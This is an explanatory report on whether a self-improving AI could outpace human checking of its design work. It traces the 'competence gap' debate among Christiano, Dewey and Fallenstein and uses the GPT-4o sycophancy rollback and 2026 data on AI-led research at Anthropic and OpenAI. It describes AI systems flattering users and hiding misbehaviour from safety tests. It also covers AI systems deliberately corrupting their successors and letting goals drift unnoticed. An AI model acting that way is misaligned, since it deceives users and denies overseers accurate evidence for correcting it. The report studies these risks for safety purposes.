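# The competence gap: whether a self-improving AI could outpace human checking of its design work

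## What does it mean for an AI to improve itself, and what is there to check?

An AI improves itself when it helps to produce a better AI system, which may in turn help to produce a better one still. Theorists have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and companies now practise parts of it. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* describes how the company hands a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Until recently people did both the designing and the checking, and the two may not speed up together. An AI might also become very good at building more powerful systems without becoming equally good at building systems that do what people want. To judge either worry, one needs to know what designing an AI system involves and what a person checking that work would look for.

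### What design work consists of

A present-day AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers do not set the weights by hand. They write a training procedure that runs the network on enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the weights, step by step, towards values that give better outputs by some measure. Engineers therefore design the system indirectly, by choosing the data, the procedure and the measure. There is no blueprint of the finished system's behaviour, so they find out what they have built largely by testing it.

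*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which deserve attention. They design experiments, which includes writing and debugging code and generating or collecting datasets. They run the experiments, which can mean just starting a program, or spreading a training run over many machines and watching for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which feed the next round of ideas. The term "design work" covers these four activities and choosing among candidate changes, but not manufacturing chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also treats software separately from hardware, partly because a company can put a better AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing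 and construction.

Most design work is incremental. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that the computing power a system needs to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. They attribute this largely to many small changes that add up, with breakthroughs playing a smaller part. A checker will therefore usually face one of a long series of modest proposals, such as a different mix of data or an extra term in a formula, that looks reasonable on its own, rather than a radically new design.

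In an older picture of self-improvement, a single program edits its own source code. Yudkowsky (2013), *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, includes a scenario in which a machine gains intelligence quickly by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing more hardware. Some current systems rewrite a little of their own software. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes AI agents that edit their own "harness", the instructions, tools, memory and control code around the network. Neither people nor AI systems can improve a large network much by reading its numerical weights and editing them directly, so the larger gains come from training. AI systems contribute to training in roughly the way human researchers do, by writing code for the next system, generating data for it and running experiments on it.

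That next system, whether wholly new or a changed version of the old one, is called the successor. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" for everything from cases where people still do almost all of the work to cases where AI does all of it. His early examples are small. In 2016 researchers used AI to find better algorithms for training neural networks, and in 2022 to design a faster way of multiplying matrices, the main operation in such networks. Anthropic uses the phrase only for an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". Ord's broader usage suits the question of checking better, because checking could become difficult well before people have left the process.

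### Good's argument and the crossover

The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could far outdo any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

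As Yudkowsky remarks, many writers have since questioned the "unquestionably". The proviso, that the machine tells people how to keep it under control, is often left out. Yudkowsky and Ord both quote the passage without it, which is reasonable because each is writing about how fast the growth would go. But the proviso matters for checking, because people would still have to decide whether to believe what the machine tells them.

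Nick Bostrom gave the argument a landmark. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), "the crossover" is the point beyond which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions", and no longer by work that others do on it. Behind this stands a schematic equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving the system, so that a recalcitrant system gains little from a given effort. Suppose that outsiders supply a constant effort P, that the system supplies an effort kI in proportion to its own intelligence I, and that recalcitrance keeps a constant value R. Then

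dI/dt = (P + kI) / R

While the system's own contribution, kI, is small compared with P, intelligence grows at a nearly steady rate of P/R. The crossover comes when kI equals P. Beyond it, the system's contribution dominates and growth approaches an exponential with a doubling time of (R/k) ln 2, because each gain increases the effort that produces the next. These results assume that R stays constant, but Bostrom allows that it may rise as the easy improvements run out.

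Ordinary tools are far below the crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, uses Google as an example. If Google made it 10 per cent faster to find things with its search engine, and its staff spent 0.5 per cent of their hours searching, they would save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement would come only 1.0005 times as fast.

Bostrom also remarks that a system that improves itself and one that designs a successor are equivalent for his purposes, which concern the speed of growth. They differ somewhat for checking, because a company that trains a successor still has the old system, can compare the two, and has an interval before it puts the new one to use. The largest training runs can take three months or more, as Chan, Winter and colleagues point out, but developers could shorten the interval by repeatedly improving one model after its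 main training.

The crossover concerns who does the designing and leaves open who approves the result. How much people contribute to a design doesn't determine how much of it they check. They might contribute almost nothing and still examine every change before it goes into use. Chen and colleagues classify self-improving systems by what the system improves and, separately, by who validates the improvement. A person may review each change, audit outcomes that an automatic signal has already scored, or play no part. In nearly all of the research they survey, a person still audits outcomes, though they acknowledge that they can see practice inside the leading companies only as far as the companies publish it.

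### What a checker has to find out

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI changed the way it trained GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It added, among other changes, a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. A reward signal is a number that the training procedure attaches to an answer; the procedure then shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. People devised this change, but an AI system could easily propose one like it. Either way, a checker would need to ask whether the change works, whether it is an improvement, and whether the new system still pursues what its makers intended.

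A change works if it does what it is described as doing. Each rating has to attach to the right answer, and a thumbs-down has to count against that answer. A single misplaced minus sign could reverse this and train the model to give people what they dislike. The training run also has to finish and leave a usable model. For much of this, a checker can rely on a specification, which is an exact statement of what a design must do, such as "Every rating attaches to the answer that received it, exactly once." A person or another program can test the code against that statement without knowing how the author arrived at the code or whether the author was human.

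A change can work perfectly and not be worth having. Whether it is an improvement depends on a comparison with the old system, and on a measure. Chen and colleagues build this into their definition: in self-improvement a system takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, where some evaluator fixes what "better" means. An evaluator may be a set of test questions, a program that scores answers or a panel of human raters, and it can mislead in quite ordinary ways. Suppose that the old model answers 70 per cent of 500 test questions correctly and the new one 72 per cent. If one treats the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

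√(0.70 × 0.30/500 + 0.72 × 0.28/500) ≈ 0.029

or about 2.9 percentage points, so a gain of two points could easily be luck. With 10,000 questions the standard error falls to about 0.6 points, and the same gain is hard to dismiss. The comparison also has to be fair, which means, among other things, that the test questions must not have leaked into the training data. These are real difficulties, but they are familiar ones, and more careful testing reduces them.

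OpenAI tested its change, and by the measures it used, the change was an improvement. *Expanding on sycophancy*, the company's later account of the episode, reports that its offline evaluations (tests that it runs before release) "generally looked good". It also reports that in A/B tests, where a small share of users receive the new version while the others keep the old one, the people who tried the new model seemed to like it.

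The new model was also sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* records that OpenAI rolled back the update to its product, which some 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. If so, the training procedure was working properly when it pushed the model towards answers that people rate highly, even though the company wanted answers that serve people well.

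The missing property is called alignment. A system is aligned when it is trying to do what its makers want. "Trying" here means that the system's behaviour steers towards some outcomes over others across many situations, including ones nobody has tested. It need not involve feelings or a conscious plan. Alignment is also distinct from competence, since an aligned system can try to repair a program and fail, and a misaligned one can score very well.

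Scores are a poor guide to whether a system is aligned, partly because any test covers only a finite set of situations, T. Two systems could behave identically throughout T even though one is trying to help and the other is trying to win approval, provided that helpful answers win approval everywhere in T. Any score based only on behaviour in T would then be the same for both. The difference would appear outside T, perhaps when a user with a bad business plan hopes to hear that it is a good one. The test can therefore measure directly whether a change raises performance on T, but it provides only limited, indirect evidence of what the system is trying to do.

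A larger T would help somewhat. Once sycophancy had embarrassed OpenAI, the company could write tests for it, and it promised to expand its evaluations to catch other problems too. But tests catch only the failings that somebody has thought of and considered worth measuring. OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and it released the update anyway.

The A/B tests were also a weak check, because they measured nearly the same thing the model had been trained for. The new signal rewarded answers that users liked, and the tests measured whether users liked the model. Some people who tried the model by hand before release did have doubts about it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule those doubts. That seems right, though it is easier to see in hindsight. Informal doubts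 are hard to weigh against a table of good results, and a company that delayed a release for every such doubt would release very little.

An exact specification of what it means to serve people well would settle the matter, but nobody has one. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, but its principles leave room for interpretation, unlike the rule about attaching ratings to answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own scheme, which records who validates a change against the current criterion but not whether that criterion is still the right one.

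Anyone who chatted with GPT-4o for long enough could see its flattery, but flaws in more capable systems may not be so visible. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. Their example is an AI system that attempts to hide its misbehaviour. Good results on a safety test could then come from a safer system or from one that had become better at hiding its misbehaviour.

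Self-improvement makes this kind of mistake more serious. OpenAI could return to an earlier version of its model. But suppose a researcher asks a sycophantic system that is doing design work whether her proposed change to the training method succeeded. It will lean towards the answer she hopes for, which biases the evidence people use to judge its successor. Ord raises a graver possibility, that a single unaligned system could deliberately corrupt all the systems that come after it, and Chan, Winter and colleagues also warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. A sycophantic assistant could do harm without any such intention, because the person checking the next change would be working from its summary of the results.

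## What is the competence gap, and where does the idea come from?

The term "competence gap" seems to have first appeared in public in 2014, when a few researchers argued online about whether people must work out in advance how an AI could improve itself safely, or could leave that problem to the AI. They were arguing about the research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Much of MIRI's work then concerned stable self-improvement, meaning how to build an agent (any system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) that is willing to modify itself and almost certainly keeps the same goal afterwards.

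That work centred on the tiling problem, which is how an agent can justifiably approve a successor that reasons as it does and keeps its goals, when the successor must in turn approve another, and so on. The name suggests a floor of similar tiles laid side by side. The problem is difficult in formal logic because an agent that relies on proofs has trouble proving that its own proofs can be trusted.

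### Christiano's case for leaving the problem to the AI

The computer scientist Paul Christiano doubted that this work deserved priority. His post *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, which the website Arbital later carried, starts from an imaginary agent A that shares our values and estimates any empirical or mathematical quantity as well as we do. Christiano calls this a "human-level" reasoner. A system that programs better than anyone alive but misjudges how a government would react to some event does not meet this demanding standard.

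Suppose that A is deciding whether to build a successor, B. Let U measure how good an outcome is by our lights, and let E stand for the expected value, which is the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A should build B if

E[U | A builds B] > E[U | A does not build B]

Each side of this inequality is an ordinary quantity, so by assumption A estimates it as well as we could. A will not predictably overrate or underrate its successor, and it needs no special theory of trust to judge one. Christiano concludes that developers will probably solve stable self-improvement on the way to human-level AI, and that they can probably hand any remaining part of the problem to such an AI safely. A commenter in the online discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a MIRI paper on the problem, had already allowed that people able to build AI might resolve the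 logical difficulty as a side effect of other work, but still thought it valuable to start from a clearly defined difficulty.

Christiano also considered the objection that a long line of successors requires extraordinary confidence at every step. He was not worried that A would be careless, since an agent with our values and well-calibrated beliefs would trade reliability against speed as we would want. However, A might rightly be so cautious that reckless competitors overtook it. Work done in advance could then save A time, but A could also do that work itself, and Christiano guessed that an early start would save little time.

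He also expected the line of successors to be short. Ten changes that each make the system 30 per cent more efficient multiply its efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or nearly 14. By then the system is so much better at designing AI that the earlier work on it is obsolete. He therefore thought it misleading to talk of "billions" of changes, when the most extreme case involves "tens".

This reasoning is hard to fault if you accept its starting point. It depends almost entirely on the assumption that an AI that designs other AIs is already as good as people at estimating everything relevant to the decision.

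### Dewey's reply

Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford, questioned that assumption in a comment on Christiano's post, writing that an AI might plausibly do most of the design work before it became a human-level reasoner in Christiano's sense. Some months earlier, *What could we do about intelligence explosion?* (Dewey, 2014), a set of talk slides, had defined self-improvement as the "design of systems with new cognitive skills" and an intelligence explosion as fast, repeated self-improvement up to superintelligence. Neither definition requires the designing system to be good at anything besides design.

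He had in mind a self-improvement cycle run by a machine that specialises in computer science and mathematics. Such a machine could be better than anyone at predicting how fast a new training procedure will run, but poor at predicting what the resulting system will do among people. Christiano's inequality requires both predictions, because U depends on all the consequences of building B. A specialised machine could therefore be able to build a successor without being able to judge whether building it is a good idea.

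People can drop out of this cycle in two ways. The machine may be better than they are at the relevant work, leaving them little to add, or it may change too quickly for them to help it effectively, even if they are still skilled enough. Suppose a team needs a month to understand one version and devise a correction, but the machine replaces each version after a week. Even an excellent correction would arrive three versions late. A slower schedule would let this team contribute again, but it would do much less for a team whose skills fall well short of the machine's. Dewey's comment is about people helping the machine, which involves more than checking it.

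Dewey called the outcome a "competence gap". The machine can improve itself and does, but it may leave the tiling problem unsolved and may balance risk differently than people would have wanted.

A machine could keep improving itself without solving the tiling problem. Today's developers find better training methods largely by trying them, and a machine could do the same, keeping whatever scored well. It would then have a successor that was good by its own measure, but no sound reason to believe that the successor shared its goals, and nothing in the process would force it to find one.

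The trouble over risk can arise even if the machine understands the tiling problem well. Suppose that a successor brings a gain G if it keeps its goals and a loss L if it does not, that the chance of failure is p, and that leaving things as they are counts as zero. Building it is then worthwhile if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which means that

p < G / (G + L)

If the loss would be 99 times as large as the gain, the machine should accept a risk of failure of up to 1 per cent. If it wrongly estimates that the loss would be only nine times as large, it will accept up to 10 per cent. The machine has misjudged how bad failure would be for people, even though its arithmetic is correct and it has no harmful goal. Christiano's reasoner is assumed to estimate such quantities well, but Dewey's specialist may not.

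Dewey also thought 30 per cent was a large gain for even a major change in machine learning. The finding by Genewein and colleagues that progress comes largely from many small changes fits his doubt. If each change gave a 5 per cent gain, it would take about 54 to match Christiano's ten changes at 30 per cent. If every change carried an independent 1 per cent chance of corrupting the system's goals, the chance of at least one corruption would be about 10 per cent over ten changes and about 42 per cent over 54. The second figure is probably too high. Each small change may be safer than a large one, and Christiano argues that related changes tend to fail together and that developers could release small improvements in batches without losing much speed. A total of 54 is also still "tens" of changes, and Dewey wasn't sure how much the point mattered.

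He concluded only that if a machine can improve itself but cannot solve the problem of stable self-improvement, it helps if people have solved it beforehand. He did not say that this made it the best problem to work on, and he shared some of Christiano's scepticism. He proposed to judge such work mostly by whether it drew skilled people into the field, and he thought that MIRI's work on the logical obstacle had done well by that standard.

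Dewey later led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, where he quantified his doubts in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*. The research it discusses includes a theory of how an agent can reason reliably about similar agents with more computing power than it has. Dewey gave about a 20 per cent chance that this research, if it matured while others did relatively little alignment research, would significantly help people to build aligned systems. He lowered the figure to about 10 per cent after allowing for others' research. He suspected that early advanced systems would not fit MIRI's formal descriptions. Relying heavily on Christiano's writing, he saw more promise in training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. One can take the competence gap seriously, as Dewey did, without believing that formal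 logic is the way to close it.

### Which two things the gap lies between

Dewey credited the term to Bostrom, who had used it in private correspondence. Bostrom's use is known only second-hand, so exactly what he meant by it is uncertain. *Competence gap*, an entry on the researcher Issa Rice's wiki, Issawiki, says that Dewey's comment appears to be the first use of the term online and that it is unclear when people first discussed the idea under other names.

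Not all participants in the thread used the term in the same way. One of them replied to Dewey that the competence gap was the main issue. This person defined a gap of zero as the point at which the AI is already as smart as all the mathematicians who could have worked on the problem in advance, and faster, and granted that advance work would then gain nothing. In this sense, the gap is how much less a machine knows about stable self-improvement, when it needs that knowledge, than human mathematicians could have found out for it.

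Christiano answered that the gap that matters is between an AI's own ability to design powerful AI and its ability to design powerful AI that will do what the original AI wants. He thought he and his critic differed mainly about the second ability, which he did not regard as "super-hard". He granted that some gap was plausible, "since I expect capabilities to be uneven", and nobody knows which ability will come first. But he expected the gap to be small, mainly because he thought an AI that could understand why its designs work would probably understand its own motivation as well.

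An AI's skill at building faithful successors serves people if the original AI wants what they want, but if it has picked up some other goal, the same skill preserves that goal from one successor to the next. Such an AI could have no competence gap in Christiano's sense and be more dangerous as a result. Christiano acknowledged this condition when he called the second ability manageable, especially if people had already built one AI that does what they want.

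In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, a reply dated 21 November, the MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein (2014) accepts much of Christiano's plan. People would build a seed agent that reasons as well as they do, with a design clean enough for them to understand. It would make ten or twenty improvements of about 30 per cent each, for a total gain of 13-fold or 190-fold, while each version watched the next for signs of deception or bad reasoning. The resulting system might then work out how to manage longer and more radical self-improvement safely. Fallenstein had not considered this argument before reading Christiano, and came to think that the plan had a good chance of working if people could get the seed agent. Fallenstein saw the main disagreement as whether people could build that agent and know that they had.

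The remaining difficulty was trusting the seed agent's reasoning on problems unlike any that people had tested it on. According to Fallenstein, who warns of possibly misrepresenting him, Yudkowsky at first thought that mathematics would be test enough. If a system proved fifty interesting theorems and leading mathematicians judged the proofs correct and insightful, he expected the superintelligence that grew out of it to keep the system's goals, whether or not those goals were ours. Fallenstein objected that proving theorems does not exercise every kind of reasoning the system would need. For instance, it does not show what an agent will do with its goals when its basic picture of the world changes. This objection seems to have shifted Yudkowsky's view significantly. It applies especially to Dewey's machine, since that machine is designed partly to be good at mathematics.

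Rice's later definition is close to Christiano's. It compares an AI system's ability to design better systems, whether or not they are aligned, with its ability to solve alignment problems. It leaves out the phrase about the original AI, and Rice applies it wherever AI algorithms create other AI algorithms, not only where a system improves itself. Rice also asks how much AI will actually help with alignment, which depends on more than ability. For example, a company could own a system that is quite capable of alignment research but use it only to raise benchmark scores.

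Human designers can have this kind of gap too. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* expresses the belief that designing aligned systems smarter than people requires more theory than designing misaligned ones. If that is right, human researchers may learn to build powerful AI before they learn to align it, and an AI that learned design from their work could inherit the same gap.

The rest of this report uses "competence gap" as Christiano and Rice do, to mean the gap within one AI system between its skill at designing more powerful AI and its skill at designing AI that does what is wanted. It uses "oversight gap" to mean how far human checking falls short of what AI-made design work needs. Either gap can exist without the other. People might catch every mistake made by an AI that is poor at alignment, or be unable to tell that another AI is excellent at it.

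### When the two gaps meet

Issawiki's *List of disagreements in AI safety* includes the competence gap among the disputes over whether Christiano's approach, and machine-learning safety research generally, can succeed. Rice complains there that such debates use very few examples and often seem to rest on differences in intuition. The table gives concrete cases to show where the danger lies. It assumes that the original AI is itself aligned, so any failure comes from the design of its successors.

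| | People can check the successors | People cannot check the successors |
|---|---|---|
| **The machine can align its successors** | A theorem prover accepts a new verifier only with a proof that it is faithful to the old one, and people can inspect the small core that makes the switch. | An aligned seed agent designs a chain of sound successors, but its makers cannot follow most of its reasoning. |
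| **The machine cannot align its successors** | A team can easily see that the new system is misaligned, but neither the team nor its AI can find a remedy in reasonable time. | Dewey's specialist in computer science and mathematics keeps producing stronger systems whose goals have drifted, and nobody notices. |

The theorem prover is a real program called Milawa, which Fallenstein describes in a comment. It starts with a small verifier, the part that decides whether a proof is valid. A user can swap this part for one that understands a richer proof language. The user must first supply a proof, which the old verifier checks, that every theorem the replacement passes also has a proof the old verifier would accept. The user can later replace the new verifier on similar terms. Milawa avoids the logical trap in the tiling problem because the code that swaps the verifiers sits in a protected layer,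 and the proofs don't have to show anything about that layer. It is a very easy case of alignment, since "what is wanted" has an exact specification. Fallenstein thought that a protected layer which only people can modify might well be enough for an AI that helps programmers with low-level tasks, but saw serious problems with relying on one for an AI that acts in the world.

In the seed agent's case everything goes well, but its makers have little evidence of that. Fallenstein expected to follow such an agent's reasoning only at a high level, and pointed out that nobody can run a hundred intelligence explosions and count how many end well. The makers may therefore be unable to tell a sound chain of successors from a corrupted one, and if they let the chain continue, they are relying on their judgement of the first agent.

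The idea of a team that can see the problem but not solve it comes from a passage that Issawiki quotes. Rice imagines how a team might reach that position in small steps. It has aligned AIs with an "IQ" of 80, trains others at 81, and finds that the new ones are misaligned and the old ones can't help. The numbers aren't meant literally, but they illustrate how a competence gap can become a problem without any sudden leap in ability. The team is safe as long as it is willing to stop. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic version of GPT-4o because people had noticed the flaw and an earlier version was available. But a team that believes a rival is about to overtake it may carry on even if it sees the flaw.

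Developers could even create a competence gap on purpose, for example by building "STEM AI", a system confined to science, technology, engineering and mathematics. According to another passage on Rice's page, this design does badly if a main use of the first advanced AI is to help build the second, because it advances technology without advancing anyone's understanding of alignment. STEM AI is fairly similar to Dewey's machine. Whether the resulting problem is visible or invisible depends on how well people can check what the system builds.

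Dewey's own case is the worst because nothing in it stops the process. Neither the machine nor the people recognise a bad successor, and the people have no particular reason to stop because the systems are improving by every measure they can read. In other projects, people might be able to test the early successors thoroughly and gradually lose that ability as the systems grow more capable or new versions come faster. *Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs*, a later proposal, addresses this gradual loss. It seeks scalable ways to track how a language model's behaviour drifts, and tests of whether a model stays stable when it modifies itself through further training. Methods like these could keep a project in the left-hand column for longer.

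## Will AI do most of AI design before it reasons as well as people in general?

Dewey's specialist is dangerous because it does most of the AI design work but still reasons worse than people about much else. Whether anyone will build such a system depends on which abilities AI acquires first.

Read literally, Dewey's premise is almost bound to be true. Christiano's human-level reasoner must match people on every empirical and mathematical question, and design work raises only some of those questions. Let t_D be the time at which AI systems can do most of the design work, and t_H the time at which they match people on everything. A system that meets Christiano's standard should also be good enough for the designer's job, so

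t_D ≤ t_H

The length of the interval between the two milestones is what matters. If a successor takes three months to build, an interval of one month makes little difference, but two years is long enough to build eight successors, one after another. The answer also depends on what counts as "most of the design work", since an AI system can write most of the code while people still make nearly all the decisions.

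### Why mathematics and programming might come first

A computer program can check a numerical answer, a proof in a formal language or a piece of code that has to pass a set of tests. Developers exploit this in training. They have a model attempt the same problem many times and use a program's marks as the reward signal. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and it can work even when the model nearly always fails. Suppose that a model solves a hard problem on 2 per cent of its attempts. The chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is

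1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

The program picks out the four or so correct attempts, and the model learns from those. Nobody has to read the other 196 or so, so the developer can repeat the process over a huge number of problems for little more than the cost of the computing.

Now suppose the task is to say which research idea is worth pursuing, and a judge replaces the program. If the judge accepts every good answer and 5 per cent of the bad ones, then out of 200 attempts the judge passes the four good answers and about ten bad ones. The model would then learn mostly from bad answers, and particularly from whatever made them convincing. A stricter judge would help, but experts who can reliably recognise a good research idea are scarce and slow, and they often disagree.

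A program can check much design work, for example by measuring whether training code runs faster or whether a model's score on a fixed test has gone up. AI companies may also have an advantage in data. In Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research points out that the companies that build the models also produce examples of how people do AI research, which they can use for training. The same article gives the opposing view of the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who expects the need for real-world data to slow AI down severely. If Davidson is right about AI research and Narayanan is right about most other fields, Dewey's order is more likely, because the shortage of data would hold back other kinds of work more than design.

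### Christiano's question in 2022

Christiano returned to the subject in a 2022 online exchange with people who shared much of Yudkowsky's outlook, asking why they expected AI to be so good at advancing AI compared with human researchers and engineers. To him, AI that wrote software seemed to behave much like AI in other fields and would probably reach human level at about the same time. He expected the automation of AI research to be gradual. Models would write mediocre code that made engineers a little more efficient, and AI would speed up research slightly before speeding it up radically.

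Christiano summarised an argument from Yudkowsky's older writing that a machine could overtake people at programming while it was still behind them elsewhere. On this argument, people are very bad programmers relative to their general intelligence because they have no "codic cortex", a part of the brain that would do for code what the visual cortex does for sight. Christiano thought this fitted the modern world poorly, because the systems that write code had learned to do so in styles and with tools much like those people use, without any new kind of perception.

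Yudkowsky's side also argued that once developers know how to build an AI that can do one science, they will have the machinery for all the others. On this view, it would be very surprising to find a general method that could produce an AI as good as people at astrophysics but not one as good at biochemistry, unless somebody had deliberately looked for such a method. Christiano expected abilities to rise together gradually, while his opponents expected them to arrive together, perhaps suddenly. Neither side expected a machine to become excellent at computer science alone, so Dewey's specialist fits poorly with both views, and only the argument about human programmers predicts it.

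AI has since advanced further in programming, compared with other work, than Christiano's remarks would suggest. He was right about how it would happen, though. AI systems learned from human code, use human tools, and took over the work in small steps. AI's lead in programming seems to come more from the fact that answers can be checked than from any special human weakness at the work.

One result might favour Yudkowsky. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast, whereas a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. People look like poor programmers by this comparison. But a model can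 time each attempt almost at once and keep whatever works, so training on checkable answers should help most with this kind of task. The comparison also doesn't show how far the researcher would get in a month.

### How much of the work AI now does

The most dramatic figures come from mathematics. FrontierMath is a test by the research institute Epoch AI, made up of original problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

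The later score is for a corrected set of 43 problems, which Epoch published in June 2026 in an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But even if errors were as common in Tier 4 as elsewhere, and the 2025 system had answered every faulty problem correctly without getting credit, its true score would still have been below 50 per cent. The rise also fits a wider pattern that Stanford's AI institute describes (Stanford HAI, 2026), in which tests meant to stay hard for years become too easy within months.

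Solving a set problem is a narrower skill than design, so figures from inside AI companies bear more directly on Dewey's premise. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In 2025 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, had told Transformer that AI models were "very far" from doing even fairly simple software engineering on their own, a judgement that now looks mistaken. Claude's share of merged code measures quantity, however, and a one-line change to a training objective can matter more than thousands of lines of routine tooling. Anthropic's engineers also still direct and review the work.

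In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that tries to measure who is in charge of each piece of work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no person does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI "collaborates" at AL3, where it can do large portions of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, where it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

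Anthropic built the index from internal records, such as Slack messages, and had its own models do the rating. The ratings might overstate the models' contribution or miss conversations in which people made the important choices. The scale also accounts for part of the steep rise. A modest improvement in ability can move many tasks from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time, so the share that Claude leads can grow many times over without comparable growth in its ability. On these figures, more than 64 per cent of the work was still at AL3 in August. If 40 per cent of that work moved up a level, Claude would lead more than half of Anthropic's research. That would satisfy one reading of Dewey's premise, although a person would still be supervising every task.

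OpenAI's figures show more about how much supervision there is. In September the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", which *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that its researchers worked. Before June the agents' total running time had been less than the total time people worked. One team had stopped holding sessions to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments.

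An AI classifier judged whether the agents succeeded on tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, and success rates generally rose from January to July. But humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and even these tasks were shorter than the longest ones in OpenAI's own definition of an intern. An intervention could presumably be anything from a brief hint to a rescue, so the figure doesn't show how much the agents depended on help.

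OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by kind of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is weak evidence about who does the planning, because OpenAI measured output in tokens (fragments of words), and deciding to abandon a project takes far fewer tokens than writing a program. The company says more directly that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

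All these figures come from companies with an interest in how fast they appear to be moving. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave a more independent account after examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR learned that research at Anthropic advances mainly with the help of AI, and much less through fully autonomous contributions. METR did see signs that autonomous contributions "will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised another of METR's conclusions, that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to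 model training on its own.

Infobae reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, saying it could help other developers go faster. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. But that judgement matches what both companies say about themselves, that AI does a large and growing share of the work and people still make most of the decisions.

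### Where the agents fell short

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents make research decisions. They gave agents the central research questions of two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike what it was built to handle. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the findings.

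Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, credit for renting processors and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers, after months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, one agent found and fixed the fault. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators in advance, and nine of the eleven who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

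The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents had started from hypotheses much like the original authors' early ideas, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when these failed, concluded that no such signal would work. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

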